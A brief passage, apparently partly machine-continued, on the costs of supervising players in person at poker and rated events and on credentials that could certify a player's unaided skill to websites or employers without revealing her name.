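Officials who watch players in person don't have to worry about faked video, but the players pay most of the cost. A $500 trip adds 5% to the price of entering a $10,000 poker tournament, but no one would pay it to play in a $15 one.

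Some of the benefit of a supervised event could carry over to online play. An organiser who had watched a player earn a high rating in a hall could issue her a credential confirming it. The player could then show it to a website or an employer without giving her name, much as she would prove that she was human. The credential would be good evidence of her unaided skill, but it would not prove to her opponents in an unsupervised game that she was playing without help.
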